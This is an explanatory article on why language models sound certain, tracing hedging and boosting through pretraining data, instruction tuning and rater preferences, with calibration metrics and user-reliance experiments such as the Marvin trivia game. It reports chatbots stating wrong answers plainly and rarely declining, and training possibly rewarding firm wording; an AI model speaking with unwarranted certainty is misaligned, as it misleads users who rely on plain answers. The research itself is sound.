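# How training data and rater preferences teach language models to sound certain

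## Sounding certain, being confident and being right

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a user asks it for the capital of Mauritania, it may answer "It's Nouakchott," "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott," or "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used these three answers to introduce *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of how people interpret a chatbot's wording.

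All three answers name the same, correct city, but they differ in their use of epistemic markers, the words or phrases that show how committed a speaker is to a claim. "I'm not sure, maybe" is a hedge, which weakens the commitment, and "I'm 100% certain" is a booster, which strengthens it. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with no marker. Participants in the study relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones, so a plain answer is not neutral.

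Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Mauritania twenty times, and it answers Nouakchott twelve times and Nouadhibou, another Mauritanian city, eight times, always in a plain statement. All twenty answers are assertive, meaning that they sound certain to a reader, regardless of what the model knows. The model's internal confidence in Nouakchott is about 0.6, since it gave that answer twelve times out of twenty. Correctness depends on what the capital actually is, so twelve answers are right and eight are wrong. A reader who gets only one answer can tell how assertive it is, but not how confident the model is or whether the answer is correct.

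Chatbots can sound certain even when they are wrong. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several of them excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Newer models do hedge when told to, but their hedges are not very informative. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the same hedge reflected different levels of internal confidence on different tasks.

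Language models seem to have some information about their own reliability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) located a signal of likely accuracy in the models' internal activations, which the models don't use when they state their confidence. Steering the output to match that signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. So the models' firm wording needs an explanation other than a lack of information, and training is the obvious place to look.

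### Whose words the model learns from

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The developer trains the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, adjusting it to make the token that actually followed more probable. The resulting base model continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. The training objective treats a fact and the phrasing around it the same way. If writers usually put "I think" before a particular kind of claim, a base model will tend to do the same, however well it has learned the claim.

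Most developers do not disclose what their models train on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Of its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.9% from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%, so very little of this text comes directly from an encyclopaedia, even though a chatbot may sound like one.

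The Olmo team scored the web pages in its training data with a classifier trained on question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The tone of those examples may therefore get extra weight before instruction tuning starts. A shorter midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens follows, and a little over half of that text comes from sources the team labels synthetic, meaning a program wrote or rewrote it. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions.

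Other developers add machine-written text earlier, during pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes four models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The team did not check most of the synthetic text for errors, reasoning that a document containing "2+2=5" has one bad token and many good ones. That may be reasonable for arithmetic. But using this much synthetic text also means that pretraining data in 2026 can include a lot of prose by earlier models, along with whatever hedging habits those models had.

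Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of example requests with good answers, so it learns to answer a question rather than just continue it. Olmo 3's instruction set has about 2.15 million prompts, some 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the tone of those answers to real people's questions came from a commercial chatbot.

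Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters supply the labels. The developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers raters chose above the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model extrapolates from their choices to score the rest.

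Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat model, was trained without human raters or a reward model at this stage. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs. In many pairs, the chosen answer comes from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected answer from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). For others, GPT-4.1 acts as an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human grader.

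Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer supplies problems and a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The model writes attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. The model has no one else's answers to copy phrasing from at this stage, but its wording can still change if some wordings receive more reward than others.

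Not all developers follow this order. The largest *K2-Horizon* model goes from midtraining directly to reinforcement learning with a checker. The team trains five specialist copies, including one for following instructions and abstention (declining to answer), merges them into one model, and only then applies supervised fine-tuning.

### Calibration against the facts and against the model

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test works for a language model. Write ŷ for the model's answer, y for the true one and p̂ for the model's confidence. Ulmer and colleagues give the condition as

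$$P(y=\hat{y}\mid \hat{p})=\hat{p}$$

so that answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100.

The standard measure of how far a model falls short, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

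$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented set of ten answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.26. Average confidence is 0.76 and seven of the ten answers are right, so comparing the averages would show a gap of only 0.06. The bins keep overconfidence at the top from cancelling underconfidence at the bottom. But a model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7 would also have an ECE of zero, and its confidence scores wouldn't help a user pick out the three wrong answers.

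Linguistic calibration is agreement between how certain an answer sounds and how often such answers are correct. Most answers don't state a numerical confidence, so measuring it requires turning their wording into a number. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging by the response alone. If the ten answers above were all plain statements, and readers took each as certain, the average decisiveness would be 1.0 and the accuracy 0.7, for an error of 0.3.

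In practice an LLM judge usually estimates decisiveness, and the judges vary in quality. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2024 scoring method with human ratings of common hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21, while its own version reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 for a newer judge on short answers. Small differences between models in the earlier studies may therefore be unreliable.

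Faithful calibration compares the wording with the model instead of with the world. It is agreement between how certain an answer sounds and the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues estimate that confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and taking the share that do not contradict the original one. For a response that makes n claims, A₁ to Aₙ,

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

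where dec is decisiveness and conf is internal confidence. The plain "It's Nouakchott" from the model that splits twelve to eight scores 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6, even though the answer is right.

A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed some falsehoods from conspiracy channels in its training data. If it plainly states the same false answer all twenty times, its decisiveness and confidence are both 1, so its faithfulness is perfect. Its linguistic calibration on such questions is very poor, because the answers sound certain and are always wrong. If the developer then makes it hedge so heavily that the claim sounds 10% likely, linguistic calibration improves a great deal, but faithfulness falls to 0.1.

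Someone looking up a fact presumably cares about linguistic calibration. Yona and colleagues object that this standard is demanding. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can meet it only by hedging all of them equally, which makes the hedges useless. Faithfulness requires only information that is in principle already in the model. The conflict also occurs in practice. In a study of 16 models, Liu and colleagues found that techniques for matching confidence to accuracy can make faithful calibration worse.

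### Where the firmness could come from

Zhou and colleagues attribute overconfident wording to RLHF, and specifically to raters' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues agree that RLHF makes the problem worse, but think the bias starts earlier, in the pretraining and instruction data. There are five candidate causes, and more than one may contribute.

The simplest explanation for why language models sound certain is that they imitate their pretraining text. If people mostly write without hedging, a model that predicts their text will too. Finding that base models hedge more on subjects where their pretraining text contains more hedging would support this explanation. A base model that hedges more than the chatbot built from it would count against it, because later training must then have removed the hedges.

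The wording of instruction data could have the same effect. After enough example answers without hedges, a model may learn to leave out "I think". To test this, researchers could tune two copies of one base model on the same questions, with answers that state the same facts, and vary only the share of answers that are hedged. If both copies then hedge equally often, the wording of the data is not the cause.

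Raters' taste for certainty is harder to isolate. If two answers have the same content and raters pick the one without hedges, they are showing that taste. But in ordinary preference data, raters who reject hedged answers may just be rejecting wrong or short ones. Ettinger and colleagues observed that chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones and that models learn to write longer answers as a result, so they limited the difference to 100 tokens in their chat data. If the bias against hedges disappears once correctness and length are equal, taste does not explain it.

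A reward model might also amplify raters' mild dislike of hedges into a strong one. Evidence for this would be a penalty on hedges much larger than the raters' own choices imply. If the penalty only matches the raters' preference, the raters are the cause.

The remaining possible cause is the scoring, which may give no points for admitting doubt, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". If scoring is a cause, models should hedge and abstain more when a developer changes it so that admitting doubt scores better than a wrong guess, while leaving the data unchanged. If they do neither more often, something else is making them sound certain.

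Researchers could separate these causes by measuring hedging after every training stage, using the intermediate checkpoints released with Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. However, the stages overlap. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is already instruction data, and the K2 Team warns that its midtraining checkpoints are not directly comparable with other developers' base models, because conversations and instructions enter so early. A recent base model may therefore have learned from a lot of chatbot prose before anyone tunes it. If it sounds certain, it learned that tone from its pretraining text, but the tone may come originally from an older model and the people who rated that model's answers.

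## How English marks certainty and doubt, and how readers take it

Linguists took the word "hedge" from everyday English in the early 1970s, and at first it had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird, and they ranked robins above chickens, chickens above penguins, and penguins above bats. Lakoff argued that "a penguin is a bird" is therefore true only to a degree, and that "sort of" modifies that degree. It is false that a robin is sort of a bird, because a robin simply is one. It is true, or close to true, that a penguin is sort of a bird, and a speaker may say so without having any doubts about penguins.

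Later linguists widened the term *hedge* to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, analysed how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and distinguished two kinds of hedge. The survey article *Hedging* gives an example of each. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes the claim itself, from blue feet to somewhat blue feet. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which leaves the claim unchanged but shows that the speaker is less committed to it.

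Approximators include adaptors such as "sort of" and rounders such as "about". A plausibility shield, such as "I think", presents the claim as the speaker's own opinion. An attribution shield passes responsibility for the claim to someone else, as in "The doctor wants you to stop smoking", an example from *You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2023).

Strictly, only shields show how sure a speaker is. The philosophical essay *Hedged testimony* excludes words like "sorta" because in "The corgi sorta splooted", the word changes what the speaker claims about the corgi. In conversation, the two kinds of hedge are harder to tell apart. A tutor who says "that's kind of a wrong answer" uses an approximator, but probably means that the answer is simply wrong.

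A typical booster in academic prose is "clearly," as in "The results clearly support the hypothesis." *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (Hyland, 1998) examines hedges and boosters in 56 research papers from eight disciplines and draws on interviews with expert informants. The use of hedges and boosters varied widely between disciplines, which Hyland attributes to each field's conventions for presenting knowledge. Two researchers who are equally sure of their results may therefore hedge at different rates because they publish in different fields.

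Some verbs also commit the speaker to whatever follows them. Lakoff's example is "Dick Cavett regrets that he is tall", which takes for granted that Cavett, a talk-show host, is tall. Linguists call such verbs factive. "Know" is factive too, but "think" and "believe" are not, since people can think things that are false. (Ulmer and colleagues list both as factive, which is a mistake.)

Evidentials show where the speaker's information came from. *Hedging* summarises the work of the linguist Wallace Chafe, who distinguished belief, induction, hearsay and deduction. English mostly uses separate words for this, such as "I hear" or "apparently", while some languages build this information into the verb. An evidential can weaken or strengthen a claim. For example, "I saw them close the bridge" is firmer than "I hear the bridge is closed."

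| Type | Example | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "The bridge is closed." | The bridge is closed |
| Approximator | "The bridge is sort of closed." | It is closed to some degree, perhaps in one lane |
| Plausibility shield | "I think the bridge is closed." | The speaker believes it is closed |
| Attribution shield | "The council says the bridge is closed." | The council said so |
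| Booster | "The bridge is definitely closed." | It is closed, beyond doubt |
| Factive verb | "Ana knows the bridge is closed." | It is closed, and Ana is aware of it |
| Evidential | "I hear the bridge is closed." | Someone told the speaker so |

### Hedging without doubt

*A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) notes that people often use hedges between superiors and subordinates to soften direct orders. It gives the example "Whenever you have some time let's give it a try." A manager who writes this to an employee is probably not expressing doubt.

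Linguists mention politeness more often than any other motive for hedging, according to *Hedging*. A hedged correction spares the listener some embarrassment. Raphalen and colleagues describe an earlier study of peer tutoring by Madaio and colleagues, in which tutors who had poor rapport with their partners gave more hedged instructions, but only if they were confident in their ability to tutor. The partners then solved more problems. Counting hedges to measure doubt would have made the more confident of these tutors look less certain.

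Hedges also protect the speaker. Someone who wrote "this may suggest" can say the claim was only tentative if it turns out to be wrong. Linguists disagree about what frequent hedging means. Some regard it as typical of people in inferior positions, but Janet Holmes found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with the listener, not to express uncertainty. In a comparison of student essays, Finns hedged more than Americans, and Finnish men more than Finnish women.

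People hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt, so the number of hedges in a text doesn't measure how much doubt the writer has. A base model that imitates people's hedging could learn to soften corrections and still state an uncertain fact without a hedge.

### How researchers find markers, and what they miss

The simplest way to measure hedging in a large collection of text is to search for words on a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of twelve hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", and seven boosters, such as "definitely". The program matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe". It also ignores any hedge or booster that follows a word like "not" or "never" within three tokens. This stops it from counting "not clearly" as a booster, but it doesn't record the doubt as a hedge either. The same rule would discard the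 booster in "No, definitely."

Short lists can also miss most of the hedging in kinds of text they weren't designed for. Zhou and colleagues collected the phrases that GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2 models used in 2023 when prompted to express certainty or doubt. Of the twenty most common hedging phrases, which include "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain", only "seems unlikely" and "it could be" contain a word on the 2026 list. That list was designed for explanations of moral judgments, so this isn't a fault in the 2026 study, but hedging rates from studies that use different lists are hard to compare.

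Zhou and colleagues used regular expressions, search patterns that can match whole phrases and their variants, to find boosters and hedges in model answers. They read answers, wrote patterns, checked 100 random matches by hand, and repeated the process six times until accuracy passed 90%, ending with 76 boosters and 105 hedges. Patterns like these can separate "certain" from "not completely certain", but they can't identify how a phrase is used in context. Raphalen and colleagues contrast "I think that you have to add x to both sides" with "I think that you are an idiot," where "I think" hardly softens anything. The problem is worse in speech. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) treats "like" as a hedge in "and then he like went over by", but not where it is a verb or makes a comparison.

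A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, so it can use the surrounding words, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes. In the tutoring recordings, the original annotators had marked almost every clause containing "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!", and Raphalen and colleagues had to relabel them. Labellers may also disagree about what a word does. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) describes a hedge detector trained on Wikipedia sentences. It classes "clearly" as a hedge because writers use it to cover for missing evidence, while the 2026 word list classes it as a booster.

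High accuracy can be misleading here because fewer than 9% of the tutoring clauses contain a hedge. A program that never found one would still be right over 91% of the time. Even people find it difficult to grade a marker's strength. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, trained classifiers to sort answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty. The classifiers were about 78% accurate, compared with roughly 84% for individual human raters, who disagreed most about the boundary between moderate and strong certainty.

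LLM judges can handle phrases that are not on a predefined list. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a judge to split each response into assertions and rate how decisive each one sounds. But language models are not very good at matching words to probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven descriptions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same description when they saw the same prediction again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. A judge does the reverse, turning words into a number, and may make similar errors that repeating the question would not reveal.

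### What probability a word conveys

Readers vary widely in the probability they attach to the same word, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note in their review of earlier research, and expert panels often read such words differently from the public. A 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues averaged people's readings of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses these averages to match hedges to levels of model confidence. The averages are a sensible starting point, but they can hide a lot of disagreement. If half of all readers took a word to mean 30% and the other half 70%, the average would be 50%, which is not how any of them read it.

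How people read an expression of uncertainty also depends on the event it describes, so no fixed table can match each expression to a probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. When events were equally common, people read it as a higher probability for those with more severe consequences. So if two side effects of a drug are equally common, and a doctor calls both "possible", patients may think the more dangerous one is more likely.

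### The Marvin experiments

Zhou and colleagues measured how people act on an answer instead of asking them for a probability. In late 2023 they recruited English speakers in the United States for a trivia game about capital cities. For each question, a fictional AI agent called Marvin offered help, and participants chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. The researchers used the hardest questions from the trivia site Sporcle so that participants would have to go by Marvin's wording rather than their own knowledge.

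In the first experiment, 25 participants each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". There was no city to judge, only a phrase. Participants relied on boosted replies 89% of the time, on plain ones 86% of the time, and on hedged ones 9.5% of the time. Individual phrases spread out much more:

| Beginning of Marvin's reply | Participants who relied on it |
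|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Far more participants relied on "likely" than on "probable", though dictionaries define the two words almost identically. "I'm pretty sure" split participants 13 to 12. Some of that split may reflect differences in caution, since two people can both take a phrase to mean 70% and only one of them decide to check. With 25 participants, small differences between phrases mean little. For example, fewer people relied on "It's very likely" (56%) than on "It is likely", and one phrase that appears twice in the results got 0% the first time and 8% the second.

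The researchers then ran a longer game with three new groups of 25. Marvin now gave full answers over 50 rounds, and participants saw the result of their choice after each round. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would also score zero, and participants had to use the markers to do better. The score did not affect their pay, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to filter out people who were not trying.

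For the first group, Marvin always boosted correct answers and hedged wrong ones. These participants made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of boosted answers and almost no hedged ones, so people can learn to use dependable verbal markers very well.

For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." (It is Port Vila.) Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time, and made the right choice in 76% of these early rounds. That score is unsurprising, because someone who trusted every booster and no hedge would have scored 75% if half of the 20 answers were wrong. More importantly, participants made the right choice only 86% of the time in the remaining 30 rounds, when Marvin's markers were accurate again.

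In the third group, Marvin made the opposite mistake, hedging five correct answers in the first 20 rounds, and participants scored only 66%. Once the markers became accurate, their scores recovered completely, to 98%. The points system does not explain why overconfidence did more lasting damage, because either mistake leaves a participant one point short of the best choice. Participants may mind losing a point more than failing to gain one. Five overconfident errors were enough to make people worse at using accurate markers for the rest of the game. It is still unclear whether the effect would last beyond 30 rounds or apply to questions that people care about.

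The 86% for plain answers is probably the most important number for explaining where firm wording comes from. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions without requesting any expression of certainty, only 5% of the answers contained a marker, and the rest were plain statements. So training can make a model sound certain just by removing "I think", without teaching it to write "definitely". Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge unprompted and keep plain statements for answers they are confident in.

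### Later studies and other languages

A 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, cited by Rathi and colleagues, found that expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Rathi and colleagues adapted the Marvin design to test whether the same person reads markers differently in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual participants each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the beginning of the model's reply. To estimate how often a boosted answer would mislead someone, the researchers then multiplied how often people relied on boosted answers by how often GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong on a separate multiple-choice test.

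| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on boosted answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Boosted GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Estimated share that would mislead | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Reliance in English was well below the 89% in the first Marvin experiment. The participants and phrases were different, so the exact level of reliance probably depends a good deal on the setup. Readers' strong reliance on plain statements seems more robust, since Rathi and colleagues report that readers relied on them even more than on boosted answers.

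When prompted to include a marker, GPT-4o mostly chose hedges in Japanese (59% of the time), whereas in English 96% of its markers expressed moderate or strong certainty. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so the model was following local usage. The extra hedging does not necessarily make Japanese users safer, because the bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English, presumably because routine hedges convey little information. The estimates in the table cover only boosted answers, which are rarer in Japanese, so they do not give the total risk for a Japanese user. A developer who tuned a model's hedging to suit English readers could not assume that the same amount would work in Japanese.

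## How often pretraining text hedges, and what a model learns from it

A base model learns when to hedge in the same way that it learns everything else, by predicting the next token. Take a text that begins "The capital of Mauritania is". The next word might be a hedge, such as "probably", or the name of a city. Training gives the model a penalty, called the loss, which is smaller the more probability the model gave to the word that the writer actually used. If the model gave hedging a probability of q, its loss is −log q when the writer hedged and −log(1 − q) when the writer did not. If a fraction p of writers hedge in this kind of context, the average loss is

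$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this function is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. Training therefore pushes the model towards hedging exactly as often as writers do in the same context. Suppose 1% of writers hedge. A model that hedges 1% of the time has an average loss of 0.056 (using natural logarithms), one that hedges 3.8% of the time has a loss of 0.071, and one that hedges half the time has a loss of 0.69. A model that gave hedges zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time a writer used one.

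The context is everything that comes before the next word, including its layout, tone and subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus mentions national capitals in two kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Share of mentions | Hedged | Hedged mentions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | 80% | 1% | 8 |
| Forum | 20% | 15% | 30 |
| Both | 100% | 3.8% | 38 |

The overall rate is 3.8%, but a model has no reason to use it when the prompt shows which kind of text it is continuing. A prompt that reads like an encyclopaedia entry draws a hedge 1% of the time, and one that reads like a forum thread draws a hedge 15% of the time. If a prompt c could belong to either, the rate is a weighted average:

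$$P(\text{hedge}\mid c)=0.01\,P(\text{encyclopaedic}\mid c)+0.15\,P(\text{forum}\mid c)$$

At even odds, that gives 8%.

The hedging rate in this calculation doesn't depend on whether the model has learned the capital. In an encyclopaedic text, a model that names Nouakchott only twelve times out of twenty would hedge 1% of the time, and so would a model that always got the answer right. The first model's uncertainty affects only which city it names.

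A model's own uncertainty could still help it predict where hedges appear, if writers tended to hedge the same facts that the model is uncertain about. Training would then teach the model to use that signal. Encyclopaedias do hedge some subjects, such as a medieval king's date of birth, more than others. So how much a base model's hedges reveal about its knowledge depends on how closely writers' doubts match the model's uncertainty.

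Experiments on "may" and "must" support the idea that models follow common usage unless the context points elsewhere. "May" can express possibility ("it may rain") or permission ("you may go"), and "must" can express an inference or an obligation. In mostly written American English, 83% of uses of "may" express possibility and 84% of uses of "must" express obligation. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested which sense a model's internal representation of each word was closer to. On isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, the base model Pythia's representation was closer to the correct sense for 99% of the possibility uses of "may" but only 27% of the permission uses, and for 98% of the obligation uses of "must" but only 19% of the inference uses. When an earlier sentence made the meaning clear, it was closer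 to the correct sense for at least 90% of each type.

The pattern did not hold for "may" in a small sample of conversations between mothers and toddlers, where GPT-2 did better on the permission sense, although the possibility sense is more common in writing. The test also measures how models interpret words like "may", whereas the copying argument is about how often they produce them.

### Writers know things that the model does not

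People mostly write about what they know, so ignorance rarely shows up in text even though it is very common. Someone who has no idea when a village was founded is unlikely to write a web page about its history, and someone who does write one has probably looked the date up. On a forum, most people who can't answer a question don't reply.

Suppose 10,000 web pages each give the founding year of a different small village, and 100 of them hedge it with a word like "probably". A model trained on these pages sees the same kind of sentence 10,000 times but each village's year only once, so it learns the sentence well and most of the years badly. If a user asks about one of the villages, the model will state a year without hedging 99% of the time, even if it picks the right year only 5% of the time. The writers who left out the hedge had good reason to, but the model copies their wording without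 knowing what they knew.

Pretraining text can also lead a model to hedge facts that it can recall reliably. Forum users might write "I think it's Canberra" about the capital of Australia, and a model continuing such a thread would hedge too, even though the answer appears thousands of times in its training data.

Scientific papers hedge a lot, but researchers use those hedges for new findings and state textbook facts plainly. Hyland wrote in *Hedging in scientific research articles* (1998) that an unhedged claim in a paper "is probably not a statement of new knowledge" (quoted in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, 2012). A model learns some obscure textbook facts poorly, and it will have seen them only as plain statements.

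This argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it directly by comparing how often writers hedge particular facts with how well a model has learned them.

### Certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) contains the best-known count of epistemic markers in pretraining text. It covers twelve phrases in the part of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. People asking questions used the language of certainty more than people answering them. Boosters appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers.

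The counts for individual phrases, which are in the study's appendix, make the first half of this result look much weaker:

| Phrase | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other hedges, such as "it could be" | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other boosters, such as "I'm sure" | 34.5 | 34.6 |

Without the phrase "I know", questions and answers contain boosters at practically the same rate. People who ask for help probably write "I know" to explain what they have already understood or tried, as in "I know how to open the file, but...", which doesn't show how sure they are of an answer. Leaving out "I think", by contrast, makes the difference in hedges slightly larger in relative terms, since the other four hedges are 2.2 times as common in answers as in questions.

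Many hedges do not express doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that 25 of 100 examples of "I think" in answers were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think this should work for you". Of 100 examples of "I'm sure" in questions, 34 admitted ignorance or established that the writer belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". A model that copies these uses learns to write "I think" before good advice and "I'm sure" when admitting that it is stuck.

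Hedges are also rare in absolute terms. Even in answers, the five hedging phrases together appear only about once every 2,300 words. A model could hedge as often as people on Stack Exchange do and still give many short answers in a row without a hedge.

### Experiments with markers in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues looked at the Pile to explain an odd result. They had added 50 phrases to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and let the model fill in the answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 answered 47% correctly after hedges and 40% after confident phrases. They had expected either no effect or better answers after confident phrases. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

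The size of the effect varied between models. On the same set of trivia questions, accuracy was higher after hedges than after boosters by 7.6 percentage points for GPT-3, 5.3 points for text-davinci-003, a later version, and 2.9 points for GPT-4, which got 82.2% right after hedges and 79.3% after boosters. In two smaller models, the difference was two points or less in the same direction. The smallest model, Ada, did slightly better after boosters, but it got fewer than one question in ten right either way.

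The researchers suggest that the models were imitating the way people use these phrases. If hedges usually introduce answers and boosters usually appear in questions, a model would learn that an answer is more likely to follow "I think it's" than "I'm certain it's". The Stack Exchange counts support the claim about hedges better than the claim about boosters. "I'm certain" and "I am certain" are nearly twice as common in questions as in answers, but together they appear fewer than two times per million words in either. Excluding "I know", boosters as a group are no more common in questions than in answers.

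Factive verbs such as "realize" accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. After "We realize it's...", GPT-3 named the right capital only 14% of the time, although it answered the same questions perfectly after many other phrases. An English writer is probably more likely to follow "We realize it's" with "late" or "difficult" than with a city, so GPT-3 may be imitating its training text here too. Rarity alone doesn't explain the errors, because there was almost no correlation between how predictable a phrase was and how accurate the answers after it were (−0.03).

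Among the questions that GPT-3 got right on the main trivia set, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 53% when the prompt contained a hedge and 55% when it contained a booster. It also spread the remaining probability more evenly across the alternatives after a hedge. So the wording of a prompt can change a model's output probabilities, which are a common measure of its internal confidence.

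The researchers then put numbers in the prompt, as in "I'm 90% sure it's...". On the main trivia set, the model answered correctly 57% of the time with this phrase. Accuracy usually peaked when the number was between 70% and 90%, and dropped at 100%. They tried seven phrasings on each of four sets of questions, and in 21 of these 28 combinations the model assigned the right answer a lower probability with 100% in the prompt than with 90%.

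To find out why, they returned to the Pile and examined how people use "100%". After removing computer code such as "width:100%", they sampled 50 uses from questions and 50 from answers. Writers negated the phrase in 44 of them, and half of those 44 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. So when people use "100%" to describe their own confidence, they are usually expressing doubt.

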